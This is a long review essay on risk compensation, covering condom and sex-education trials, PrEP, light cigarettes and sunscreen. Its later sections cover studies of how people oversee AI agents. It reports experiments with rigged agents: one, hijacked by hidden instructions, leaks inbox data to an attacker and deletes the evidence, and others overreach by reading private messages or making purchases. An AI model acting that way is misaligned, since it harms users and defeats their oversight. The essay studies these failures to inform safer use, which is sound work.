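Kajubi, Kamya and colleagues (2005) got a much less encouraging result in *Increasing Condom Use Without Reducing HIV Risk*. They tossed a coin to decide which of two poor communities near Kampala would get condom workshops for men aged 18 to 30. In three-hour sessions, nurses showed how to use a condom, and the men practised on a model and rehearsed persuading a reluctant partner. Men in the other community heard a short talk about AIDS. Both groups received coupons for free condoms.

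Over six months, men in the workshop community redeemed an average of 110 coupons each, compared with 13 in the other community. Half of the men in the workshop community redeemed none, so those who redeemed any averaged about 220. Some of them probably gave condoms away or stored them.

Men in the workshop community also reported more partners. Their average for the previous six months rose from 2.13 to 2.44, while the average in the other community fell from 2.20 to 2.03. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance variation among the men, although the typical man in both places reported no change. By the end, 8.5% of men in the workshop community had gone six months without sex, compared with 17% in the other community, but this difference is less certain.

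Kajubi and colleagues concluded that the extra partners seemed to offset the gains in condom use, but their figures support a slightly different account. In the workshop community, the average number of partners with whom a man had *any* unprotected sex fell by 0.02, so all of the increase in partners was in those with whom men said they always used condoms. The workshop community did worse in the comparison mainly because this number fell further in the other community, by 0.13, and that difference could be due to chance.

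Similarly, the share of men who had any unprotected sex stayed at 32% in the workshop community but fell to 22% in the other. After adjustment for age, education, marital status and earlier behaviour, men in the workshop community had about 50% higher odds of unprotected sex, but the data are also compatible with no difference.

The trial compared only two communities, so a local event or a difference between them could have caused any of these changes, as Kajubi and colleagues acknowledge. They also lost touch with 28% of the men in the workshop community and 18% in the other, and didn't test anyone for HIV. The trial is decent evidence that distributing many more condoms can fail to reduce risky sex, but much weaker evidence that the workshops increased HIV infections.

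### Why the two trials came out differently

The Kenyan lesson made some partners look more dangerous and others less, so a girl could act on it by choosing a different partner. The Ugandan workshops offered protection with any partner, and gave men little reason to prefer a less risky one. In Peltzman's terms, the workshops reduced the expected harm from having another partner, while the lesson made the riskiest partners seem more harmful.

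The Kenyan lesson also gave most of its audience new information, whereas most Ugandans already knew about condoms and their workshops concentrated on skill, access and embarrassment. Most of the Kenyan girls had never had sex, but nearly all the Ugandan men had, so the Kenyan trial is better evidence about people who haven't yet had sex.

The results differ partly because the researchers could measure different things. In Kenya, too, more teenagers reported having sex and more boys reported several partners. If Dupas had only had her survey, as Kajubi and colleagues did, the Kenyan lesson might have looked like another failure. But she also counted pregnancies, and that changed the conclusion. A count of infections in Kampala might have changed the conclusion there too, or confirmed the worry.

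Some advice on AI agents resembles the Kenyan lesson, such as a page explaining that an agent with an email login and open internet access is far more dangerous than one confined to a single folder. A tutorial on building a sandbox for any purpose is closer to the Ugandan workshops, because it makes every use safer without steering people away from the most dangerous ones.

### Condoms in American schools

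Surveys of American schools found little sign that free condoms increased sexual activity. *Condom availability in New York City public high schools* (Guttmacher, Lieberman and colleagues, 1997) compared 7,119 students in New York, where schools offered condoms along with HIV education, with 5,738 in Chicago, where they didn't. Students in the two cities were equally likely to be sexually active. *Teenage Sex Rate Does Not Increase With Condom Use* (Gauck, 1998) reports that 59.7% of the New York students were sexually active and that 60.8% of those students had used a condom. Guttmacher and colleagues concluded that the programme had a modest effect on condom use and none on the rate of sexual activity.

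A comparison of two cities at one time can't show whether the programme changed sexual activity. If New York's students had been less sexually active than Chicago's before the programme, equal rates afterwards would mean that activity had risen. A survey of 4,166 students (Blake, 2003) has a similar problem. Students at schools that provided condoms were less likely to have had sex, but these programmes came with community discussion, and the communities that adopted them may have differed in other ways.

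Buckles and Hungerman (2018) used a stronger method and got a worse result. In *The Incidental Fertility Effects of School Condom Distribution Programs*, they followed changes within counties as programmes began, and estimated that access to condoms in schools increased teenage births by about 12%. According to WORLD's *For ’90s teens, free condoms led to more pregnancies*, their data covered 484 schools in 22 districts, mostly in large cities, and most programmes began in 1992 or 1993. They compared teenagers both with women aged 20 to 24 in the same places and with teenagers whose schools didn't provide condoms, so anything that raised births among all young women in a county, such as a local economic boom, is unlikely to explain the increase.

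Births can rise even if nobody has more sex. In Blake's survey, sexually active students at schools that provided condoms were twice as likely to use them but less likely to use other contraception. Suppose 40 girls who used no contraception switch to condoms, and their chance of pregnancy in a year falls from 50% to 15%. That prevents 14 pregnancies. If another 200 switch from the pill to condoms, and their chance rises from 5% to 15%, that adds 20. Total pregnancies rise by six because most of the girls gave up a more effective method. A guide to sandboxing OpenClaw could increase harm in the same way if it drew people away from a more restricted agent.

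Switching probably isn't the whole explanation, though. WORLD reports that gonorrhoea also rose. Condoms protect against gonorrhoea and the contraceptive pill doesn't, so a switch from the pill to condoms should have reduced it. More sex, or more partners, would fit both increases better.

Counselling seems to have mattered a lot. In the working-paper version, Buckles and Hungerman (2016) put the overall increase at about 10% and traced it to places where schools could hand out condoms without mandatory counselling. Districts were not randomly assigned to require counselling, so those that did may have differed in other ways. The finding still helps reconcile their result with the surveys, since New York's programme included HIV education and students in Blake's condom schools were more likely to have been taught how to use condoms. Russell, in *Researchers*, quotes Buckles and Hungerman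 urging caution about applying results from the early 1990s to later teenagers, who have less sex and fewer pregnancies.

### Courses that teach both abstinence and safer sex

Comprehensive sex education is a form of conditional advice, since it usually recommends waiting and also explains how to reduce the risks. According to Dupas, a 2008 review by Douglas Kirby of 56 American studies found that most abstinence programmes didn't delay first sex, while about two thirds of comprehensive programmes seemed to delay it and increase condom use. If explaining condoms undermined advice to wait, the comprehensive programmes should have been worse than the abstinence programmes at delaying sex.

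Reviews like this count successful programmes, so they don't measure how large the benefits were. In 2022, Nicholas Mark and Lawrence Wu estimated the effect on teenage births by tracking American counties before and after they received federal money for more comprehensive sex education. Births fell by a little over 3%. That is a much smaller change than in the African trials, but it covers whole counties, including teenagers who never took the courses.

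Abstinence courses sometimes delay first sex. In a trial published in 2010, John Jemmott and colleagues randomly assigned 662 African American pupils aged about 12 to one of several courses. Two years later, about a third of pupils from the eight-hour abstinence course had ever had sex, compared with nearly half from the general health course. The abstinence course encouraged pupils to wait until they were ready, not until marriage, and it didn't disparage condoms. Courses that taught both abstinence and safer sex didn't clearly delay first sex, but fewer of their pupils reported several partners.

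For pupils this young, well-designed abstinence advice was better at preventing them from starting to have sex, while combined advice was better at limiting their number of partners. Neither clearly raised sexual activity. The Kenyan curriculum and Jemmott's course both taught abstinence but had different results, so one example isn't enough to judge the whole approach. Evidence on large programmes is less favourable to abstinence advice. Angrist and colleagues cite a study of 22 African countries that found no link between American-funded abstinence programmes and lower rates of pregnancy or risky sex.

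### HIV-prevention pills

People do seem to take more sexual risks when they use PrEP, pills that people without HIV take regularly to avoid catching it, but the overall result is still good. In 2018 Michael Traeger and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of gay and bisexual men who took the pills. Most of the studies that tracked condom use found an increase in sex without condoms. The odds of rectal chlamydia, which the pills don't prevent, rose by about 59%. Men on the pills also get tested more often, so some of that increase may reflect infections that doctors would previously have missed.

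HIV infections still fall sharply when men take the pills. In England's PROUD trial, which reported in 2016, 544 gay and bisexual men either started the pills immediately or waited a year. There were 1.2 infections per 100 men a year among those who started immediately and 9.0 among those who waited, a reduction of 86%. The men knew whether they were taking the pills, so the 86% already includes the effect of any extra risks they took because they felt protected.

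The pills still protect a man well from HIV if taking them leads him to give up condoms, but not if he also forgets the pills. Similarly, software isolation can protect a user who becomes careless, as long as it stays in place. Advice to check every action can't, because a careless user stops checking. Even when the user is protected, other people may not be. A man on the pills can still catch chlamydia or syphilis and pass it to a partner who never chose to rely on the pills.

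## When have claims of lower risk made things worse?

The clearest case is the "light" cigarette. Smokers who switched to light brands took in about as much tar as before, and the switch gave some of them a reason not to quit. Sunscreen is a weaker example. In two randomised trials, holidaymakers given a stronger sunscreen sunbathed for longer. But in another trial, people who applied sunscreen every day got fewer cases of one type of skin cancer, and probably fewer melanomas.

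### What the smoking machine measured

After research in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, manufacturers set out to lower their cigarettes' "tar", the residue in smoke that contains many of its cancer-causing chemicals. American tar ratings came from a machine that took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. Industry researchers had chosen those settings arbitrarily in the 1930s, according to the US National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001). By this measure, the average cigarette's tar fell from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12.0 in 1997.

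Manufacturers achieved much of the fall by cutting rings of tiny holes in the filter, which let in air that diluted the smoke when the machine puffed. A smoker's lips or fingers could easily cover the holes. Among 32 American brands, air made up as much as 83% of a machine's puff. Covering every hole on the most ventilated cigarette could in principle give a smoker almost six times as much smoke from a puff of the same size.

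The amount of nicotine in the tobacco had changed much less than the ratings. Some brands rated at 0.1 milligrams of nicotine contained 8.7 to 11.2 milligrams, while the average American cigarette contained 10.2.

### How smokers compensated

Most smokers are addicted to nicotine, so they compensated for the lower yield of light cigarettes. They took bigger, faster and more frequent puffs, covered the filter's ventilation holes, or smoked more cigarettes a day. Smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, so smokers who recovered the missing nicotine also recovered the missing tar. *Post-puff respiration measures on smokers of different tar yield cigarettes* found no link between a cigarette's rating and how smokers breathed in after a puff, so the puffing itself may have mattered more than the deeper inhalation people often describe.

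The National Cancer Institute concluded that people who chose to switch to lower-nicotine brands appeared to compensate completely. Japanese researchers found a smaller effect in *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake*. They measured cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, in smokers' urine. Based on the nicotine yields on the packets, smokers of the lightest brands should have had one eleventh as much cotinine as smokers of the strongest, but they had slightly more than half. The two results may not conflict, because the Japanese study compared different people, and smokers of the lightest brands were also more eager to quit, so they might have taken in less nicotine whatever they smoked.

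Total harm depends heavily on how much smokers compensate. If they compensate completely, as in the ILO Encyclopaedia's cigarette example, any growth in the number of smokers increases total harm. If everyone instead got the 47% reduction in the Japanese figures, and disease fell in proportion, the number of smokers would have to grow by almost 90% to cancel the benefit.

### Why the early evidence looked good

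Studies in the late 1960s and 1970s found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar cigarettes. The National Cancer Institute thinks differences between smokers could explain this. People who chose light brands tended to worry more about their health, and some probably cut down or quit later. Researchers who asked about smoking only once still counted them as light-cigarette smokers.

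Many researchers also compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day, which can hide compensation. Suppose a smoker goes from 20 ordinary cigarettes a day to 25 light ones. Comparing this person with people who smoke 25 ordinary cigarettes a day will make the light brand look beneficial, even if switching did the smoker no good.

The American Cancer Society ran two large studies more than 20 years apart. Smokers in the second used brands with much lower tar ratings, but their risk of lung cancer was higher, even after researchers accounted for how many cigarettes they smoked and for how long. Other things could have changed between the two studies, but national death rates didn't show the expected benefit either. The National Cancer Institute concluded that fifty years of changes to cigarettes had produced no evident gain in public health.

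### An alternative to quitting

Cigarette companies aimed light brands at smokers who were thinking of quitting, and many smokers switched for their health. *Brand switching and toxic chemicals in cigarette smoke* reports an American survey in which 43% of telephone respondents said they had changed brands or styles at some point to reduce their risk.

It is harder to tell how many of these smokers would otherwise have quit. A 2003 survey covered 30,800 people who had smoked in the previous year. Those who had ever switched to a lighter cigarette were more likely to have tried to quit that year (51% against 41%), but only 4.3% had recently succeeded, compared with 7.0% of the others. The gap was widest among those who had switched as a way of quitting, who may have found quitting hardest. People who had switched only to reduce harm quit about as often as people who had never switched. In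 another study, which followed smokers from 1989 to 1993, switching to a lower-tar brand made no difference to whether they later quit.

The evidence about what the tobacco companies intended is much better. In 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had falsely marketed light cigarettes as less harmful "in order to keep people smoking and sustain corporate revenues", in a passage quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. She found that they had known for decades that these cigarettes did not meaningfully reduce risk. The National Cancer Institute cites a 1975 company memo on tests in which Marlboro and Marlboro Lights gave smokers the same amounts of tar and nicotine. An appeal court unanimously upheld the main findings in 2009, according to the Justice Department's brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*.

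The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* banned tobacco companies from using words such as "light", "low tar" and "mild", and ordered them to publish corrections. The companies appealed, and the corrections didn't appear in newspapers and on television until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. Signs in shops followed in October 2023.

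### Holidaymakers with stronger sunscreen

A sunscreen's sun protection factor (SPF) measures how well it delays sunburn. In 1997 Philippe Autier and colleagues randomly assigned 87 French and Swiss people aged 18 to 24 to use either an SPF 10 or an SPF 30 sunscreen on their summer holidays. Neither the participants nor the medical staff knew which sunscreen each person had, and everyone was told that the study was about moles. *Sunscreen use and intentional exposure to ultraviolet A and B radiation* (Autier, Doré and colleagues, 2000) reports a second trial with the same design, which produced results for 58 French and Belgian holidaymakers. Most of them carried a meter that recorded ultraviolet light.

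| Measure | SPF 10 | SPF 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1997: sunbathing per day (mean) | 2.6 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 1997: all time in the sun during the holiday (mean) | 58.2 hours | 72.6 hours |
| 1998: sunbathing per day (median) | 2.4 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 1998: UVB, the light that causes most sunburn, during recorded sunbathing (median) | 5,891 joules per square metre | 5,863 joules per square metre |

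The 1998 difference in sunbathing narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it closely matches the first result. In both trials, the two groups got sunburnt about equally often.

The holidaymakers didn't know how strong their sunscreen was, so a reassuring label can't explain the extra sunbathing. They probably stayed out until their skin felt hot or began to burn. As the 1998 holidays went on, the SPF 30 group also started sunbathing earlier in the day and did more of it when UVB was strongest, perhaps because they had learned that they could.

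Autier and colleagues suspect that sunscreen, by delaying the warning that sunburn gives, lets people take many doses of ultraviolet light that are each too small to burn but may still contribute to melanoma. The trials can't confirm this, because they didn't measure cancer and everyone used sunscreen. The meters also recorded almost the same total UVB in both groups, although there were too few people to rule out a moderate difference.

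Participants in 1998 applied too little sunscreen to get the protection on the label. They used only 8 or 9 grams per day of sunbathing, while covering an adult as thickly as laboratories do when they test SPF takes about 30. At that thickness, SPF 30 lets through a third as much burning radiation as SPF 10, which should easily have made up for the SPF 30 group staying out about a quarter longer. Like the tar rating, the SPF rating came from a laboratory procedure that ordinary users didn't follow.

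### Daily sunscreen in Queensland

In a trial in the Australian town of Nambour, Adèle Green and colleagues asked a randomly chosen half of 1,621 adults to apply sunscreen every day and let the rest use it as they liked. After four and a half years, the daily group had developed about 40% fewer squamous-cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer, according to Relias Media's *Year-Round Sunscreen and the Prevention of Skin Cancer*. *Is There Truly No Benefit with Sunscreen Use and Basal Cell Carcinoma* reports that the trial found no protection against basal-cell carcinoma, an even more common skin cancer.

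Ten years after the trial ended, the daily sunscreen group had had 11 new melanomas and the other group 22, though the margin of error just included no effect. If daily sunscreen led people to spend more time in the sun, these figures already include any melanomas that resulted.

People in Nambour were exposed to strong sun on the way to work or the shops, and daily sunscreen protected them during time they would have spent outdoors anyway. The young holidaymakers used it while sunbathing. Interviews in *Aware, motivated and striving for a ‘safe tan’* suggest how that can go wrong, as the holidaymakers interviewed relied almost entirely on sunscreen, covered up very little, and often failed to reapply it even though they knew they should.

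An employee whose company already requires them to use an agent is much like the people of Nambour, so advice about isolating the agent should mostly help. Someone who wants a sandbox in order to give the agent access to their email and bank account is more like the sunbathers.

### When reassurance backfires

Light cigarettes and holiday sunscreen both protected people less than their ratings implied, and people used them to keep smoking or to stay in the sun longer. Men in the Ugandan condom trial, who reported more partners, may have done something similar. The harm from smoking and sunbathing also takes years to appear, so people can't discover the mistake in time to correct it.

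Reassurance doesn't always backfire when protection is weak and harm is delayed. Sunscreen helped in Nambour, even though it is imperfect and skin cancer takes just as long to develop there. The danger is greater when protection removes an early warning but not the delayed harm. Sunscreen can do this by preventing a burn. A sandbox could do it by stopping an agent from deleting its owner's files, which the owner would notice at once, but not from leaking passwords, which the owner might not discover for months.

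Cigarette companies also profited from the gap between the machine ratings and what smokers inhaled. They found that smokers abandoned brands that actually delivered less nicotine, so they designed cigarettes that got low ratings from the machine but still satisfied smokers. A company that sells AI agents has a similar reason to make them look safe without making them less useful, but a security agency or an independent researcher usually doesn't.

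### Sellers and independent advisers

A brand name like "Light" is very different from Microsoft's advice on OpenClaw, which put a plain warning before the precautions. The National Cancer Institute describes how the tobacco industry learned that explicit health claims made smokers think about their health, and how its advisers recommended suggesting healthfulness through pictures instead. If the advisers were right, a guide that opens with the dangers should reassure readers less than a comforting product name would. But this is an inference from marketing advice, and nobody seems to have tested it on guides to AI agents.

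Independent advisers with no cigarettes to sell also got light cigarettes wrong. In 1966 the US Public Health Service concluded that the evidence "strongly suggests" that smoke with less tar and nicotine is less harmful, according to *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy*. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco* reports that Australian health authorities published machine ratings from 1967, and that packets there carried them until 2006. A smoker who took in less tar would probably have been safer, but the officials relied on ratings from a machine that didn't smoke the way people do. A security agency could make the same mistake if it recommended a setup because it blocked attacks in a laboratory, without checking what people connect to it at home.

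The National Cancer Institute responded that anyone who claims a cigarette is less harmful should have to prove it, with evidence of both what smokers take in and what it does to their bodies, before telling smokers of a benefit. Such a strict rule made sense because quitting was much safer, and a false claim could draw smokers away from it. Applied to AI agents, the same rule would block even the advice to use a throwaway account, because nobody has measured how much harm that prevents. Withholding such advice would make little sense for people who are going to run the agent anyway, but more sense for people who would otherwise leave it alone.

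## Do people take less care when software protects or warns them?

People who run AI agents seem to take less care when they feel protected, but many took little care to begin with. In a test by Anthropic, paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command 86% of the time. Software developers say they grant permissions more readily when the agent is in a sandbox, and chatbot users reported checking answers less when a tool flagged doubtful ones. Nobody appears to have measured whether protected users of agents have more incidents than unprotected ones.

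### Antivirus software and insurance

People who know they have antivirus software might open attachments they would otherwise delete. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University looked for this kind of risk compensation in 2016, using records of what more than 200 people did on their home computers and a survey of 249 people. The study was exploratory and, like most of the helmet research, couldn't separate the effect of the protection from the habits of the people who choose it.

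In Eric Jardine's survey of 1,072 people, published in 2020, users of commercial antivirus software were more likely than non-users to report a security incident in the past year. This could reflect strong compensation, since the software should have made incidents rarer, but there are two other possible explanations. Many people presumably buy antivirus software because they have just had an incident. The software also detects infections that other people never notice. If 10% of both groups pick up a virus, and everyone with antivirus software finds out but only half of the others do, antivirus users will report incidents at twice the rate of non-users.

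Jardine adjusted for both problems and still found a difference. It shrank by about seven percentage points for each year that people had used the software, which fits his theory that new protection can do harm at first but has little effect later. Reverse causation would produce the same pattern, though, because if people buy the software after an attack, recent buyers are more likely than long-time users to have had an incident in the past year.

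Studies of insurance test for moral hazard, because insurance pays for a loss without making it less likely. In an experiment with 4,800 participants in four countries, cyberinsurance did not make people behave more riskily. This is mildly reassuring about employees who expect the IT department to fix any damage. But people in an experiment can't lose their own photos or bank logins, so they have less reason to be careful even without insurance, which leaves less care for insurance to reduce.

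### Approval fatigue

Carelessness is easier to measure with AI agents than with antivirus software because the companies that sell agents can see what their users approve. The more permission prompts users see, the less attention they pay to each one, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports that Claude Code users approve roughly 93% of prompts, slightly below the 97% that the company reported in August. Most commands are probably harmless, so neither approval rate proves that users are careless.

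A better measure is whether people refuse dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

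These results may exaggerate the problem. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad approval couldn't damage anything of theirs. Part of the decline over a session may come from who was still being tested, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if people were three times as attentive in their own work as the testers were, they would miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

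The same users are less passive in other situations. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, they reject 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is probably easier to judge than a line of shell code, and there are fewer of them. (People may also reject a plan because they want a different design, which has nothing to do with safety.)

Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active Claude Code command-line users had written rules letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users tired of clicking can either set up a sandbox, which is safe but needs configuring for each new capability, or turn off the prompts by starting the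 program with an option whose name includes "dangerously". Even at Anthropic, hardly anyone reviews every action. Staff told Willison that "almost every single person" there uses auto mode.

People stop reading prompts because the prompts are tedious and nearly always harmless. They would stop even if they felt no safer, so most of this inattention isn't risk compensation. But approval fatigue still matters for safer-use guidance, because a guide that relies on users reviewing every action may lose most of its effect within one long session, even if the guide makes nobody feel safer.

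### Relaxing inside a sandbox

A sandbox can provide some of the protection that users' attention was failing to provide. Anthropic added one to Claude Code that lets the agent read files and write inside its working folder but blocks network access by default, and permission prompts fell by 84%. "A tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight," Anthropic writes, and it publishes a ready-made container in which the agent can run unattended. This is deliberate risk compensation, in which users gain some safety and give up part of it for convenience, much as Peltzman's driver gives it up for speed.

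Relying on a sandbox instead of oversight is sensible if the sandbox covers the same dangers. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can't access most of the user's computer, but a hijacked agent could still damage the folder the user has shared with it. A user who has stopped watching because the virtual machine feels safe loses the chance to notice the agent rewriting the wrong spreadsheet as it happens.

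Some developers say they take less care when software limits what an agent can do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use coding agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55.1% said the same when safeguards limited risky actions. Three of the 18 interviewees said they paid less attention to requests in a controlled environment. One survey respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay constant attention.

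These answers are good evidence of an intensity effect, since people say they allow more because they feel protected. They don't show that people end up taking more risk, because someone who lets an agent delete files in a disposable virtual machine may be much safer than someone who lets it only read files on a work laptop.

Many respondents also described limits that a sandbox might not change. About 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 59% said the same of email or other personal information. OpenClaw users may not set the same limits, because many people install it to use their email, which coding agents rarely need.

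People also seem to overstate their own care. Seven in ten respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the behavior of Anthropic's testers. A third of them admitted they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the real share is higher. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything.

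### Trust that builds with use

Users also give agents more freedom as they get used to them, even without any new protection. Anthropic studied this in February 2026 using millions of interactions, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. New users of Claude Code automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions. Anthropic later reported that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often.

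Agents are also working for longer. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* summarises a study in which the longest-running Claude Code sessions grew from under 25 minutes of uninterrupted work to over 45 in three months. The rise was steady across model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it.

The study attributes the shift towards automatic approval to "a steady accumulation of trust" (reposted in The Greek Courier, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). It also allows that some people may have wanted more autonomy all along and taken a few weeks to change the setting, since Claude Code asks for approval by default. People who disliked working with an agent may also have given up, leaving more trusting people among the "experienced users". That would raise the average rate of automatic approval even if nobody's trust had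 changed.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. Anthropic thinks they have moved from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong, which could be just as safe. But an agent that rarely stops to ask gives its user more reasons to interrupt, so more interruptions don't show that users catch a larger share of its mistakes. Users can also step in too late, as happened to Summer Yue, whose inbox was already disappearing when she ran to her computer. Anthropic concedes that this kind of supervision works only for people who are technical and attentive enough to notice the agent starting to go wrong.

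### Warnings that people take as reassurance

A warning could make people more careful, or it could persuade them that somebody has the danger under control. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of warning on 303 people. They built a simulated workplace, HAT-Lab, with nine tasks, and rigged the agent in every one. One email agent, for instance, collected personal details from the inbox, sent them to an attacker and deleted the evidence. Another agent gave a patient a dangerously high depression score because of instructions hidden in a questionnaire.

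Each participant did three tasks with one kind of warning. Some saw a disclaimer at the start, some a small reminder beside every reply, and some an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output looked suspicious. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable. Overall, 8.6% noticed something with the disclaimer, 20% with the reminder and 25% with the alert. The alert's benefit varied a lot between tasks.

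| Task | Noticed something with the disclaimer | Noticed something with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Answering email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Choosing transport for a trip | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to how hard each problem is to check. A user can spot a wrong word in a cover letter at a glance, but finding out what an email agent sent and deleted takes work. That is a bad sign for OpenClaw users, who often connect their email.

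The experiment gave every group a warning, so it can't show whether the disclaimer helped at all. The paper also gives the sizes of the three groups as 101, 103 and 99 people in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. With groups of 60, the difference between 20% and 25% is about three people. The finding that interruptions worked better than a disclaimer is more believable, partly because only 24% of the people shown the disclaimer confirmed having noticed it.

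Stronger warnings didn't make people less observant. More worryingly, many of the people who saw a reminder or an alert and still missed the attack said they trusted agents more afterwards. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have taken the warning as a sign of a well-built system, and readers could take a long list of precautions from a reputable company the same way.

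Another possible explanation is that a better warning changes who misses the attacks. Sceptical people were more likely to notice an attack, so a better warning leaves fewer of them among those who missed one. In a hypothetical group of 100 participants, 30 are sceptics whose trust never rises, and 70 trust the agent more after any smooth session. With a weak warning, 6 sceptics and 3 of the others notice the attack, and 74% of the people who missed it report more trust. With a strong warning, 20 sceptics and 5 of the others notice it, and the figure rises to 87% because fewer sceptics remain among those who missed it, even though the warning reassured no one.

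Reported trust is also different from adoption. Participants gave their ratings at the end of a paid session of about 40 minutes with a simulated agent. They didn't decide whether to install it at home, connect their own email or turn off its prompts. Whether people use software often depends on things other than trust, such as whether they need it or their employer requires it.

The study came closest to measuring adoption with a question about recommending the system, but a recommendation on a questionnaire doesn't show that anyone new installed it. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those whose trust had risen gave an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 4.03 for the rest. In the alert group, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

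### Leaving the checking to a tool

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) studied warnings over a longer period, although with chatbots rather than agents. They gave 45 frequent users a browser extension in which a second AI model reviewed each chatbot answer for problems such as overconfidence or invented facts. The extension recorded these problems silently in the first week and displayed them in the second.

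Of the 45 participants, 44 said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. Yet participants reported doing less checking while it was on, with lower average scores for all five habits in the survey, including checking sources and asking follow-up questions. Only the fall in looking for alternative viewpoints, from 3.64 to 2.93 on a five-point scale, was clearly larger than chance would produce.

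Participants' comments suggest why. Thirteen described the tool as something like a reminder, a check or a safety net, and one felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". The study probably offers the most direct sign of risk compensation in the research on AI users, but the evidence is still weak. No comparison group went without the tool in the second week, and people may have been asking about less important things by then. The questions also covered different periods.

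In the conversation logs, people asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after 10.8% of flagged answers when they could see the flag and 8.7% when it was hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. But this analysis covered only flagged answers. If people were relying on the tool, they would have checked unflagged answers less, and the analysis would have missed any such drop.

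Relying on such a tool is sometimes reasonable. Suppose 10 of every 100 answers are wrong, and a user who checks half of the answers at random finds 5 errors. If the user instead checks only flagged answers, and the tool flags 7 of the errors, the user finds more errors with less effort. If the tool flags only 3, the user finds fewer errors and may feel safer. In 75% of test cases, the reviewing model in this study agreed with the researchers about whether a conversation had a problem, so an unflagged answer could still be wrong.

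The effect may also reverse when the tool is removed. Two to three weeks after the study, 26 of the 45 participants said they verified answers more than they had before it began. If so, a temporary warning might teach people a habit of checking that they would lose if the warning were permanent. But after two weeks in a study of AI safety, people may say they check more because they feel they should.

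### People who wrote their own rules

Many guides tell users to decide in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that this can work worse than being asked about every action. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, Yan's term for actions that went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

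One group approved or refused each of the agent's actions. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. People in a third group first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. After adjustment, the share of unrequested actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in the group with rules than in the group that reviewed every action (uncertainty range 8 to 32 points). This means about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person got through in the group with rules.

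The rules themselves allowed very little. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133. People in this group were also more willing to approve the same actions when the agent asked.

| Overreach action | Approved by people who reviewed every action | Approved by people whose rule was "ask" |
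|---|---|---|
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 67% |

This looks like risk compensation. People who had written rules may have felt they had already dealt with the danger, and so looked less closely at each request. Approval fatigue can't easily explain the result, because the group with rules saw only 11 prompts on average, compared with 18 for the group that approved everything.

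But the experiment didn't isolate risk compensation. If rules made people careless by making them feel protected, people with rules should have felt more in control than the others. They didn't, and all three groups reported high levels of control. The designs also differed in other ways, including when people made decisions and which actions they saw, so the rules may not have caused the difference. Choosing "ask" for spending might simply lead someone to think of spending as something the agent may do with permission.

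The table also exaggerates the difference in attitudes. Someone who chose "never" for private data wouldn't see a prompt to read private messages, so the right-hand column leaves out some of the most cautious people. But this omission can't explain the overall 20-point gap, because the overall figure counts everything the "never" rules blocked.

Recruitment is a smaller concern. Late in the study, Yan added people only to the group with rules, so assignment was no longer fully random, but the gap was 25 points among people recruited earlier. The definition of failure is more debatable, because nobody could lose real money or privacy and some participants may have decided that they wanted the lounge pass. Still, when participants' rules triggered a prompt for something they had said beforehand the agent should never do, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

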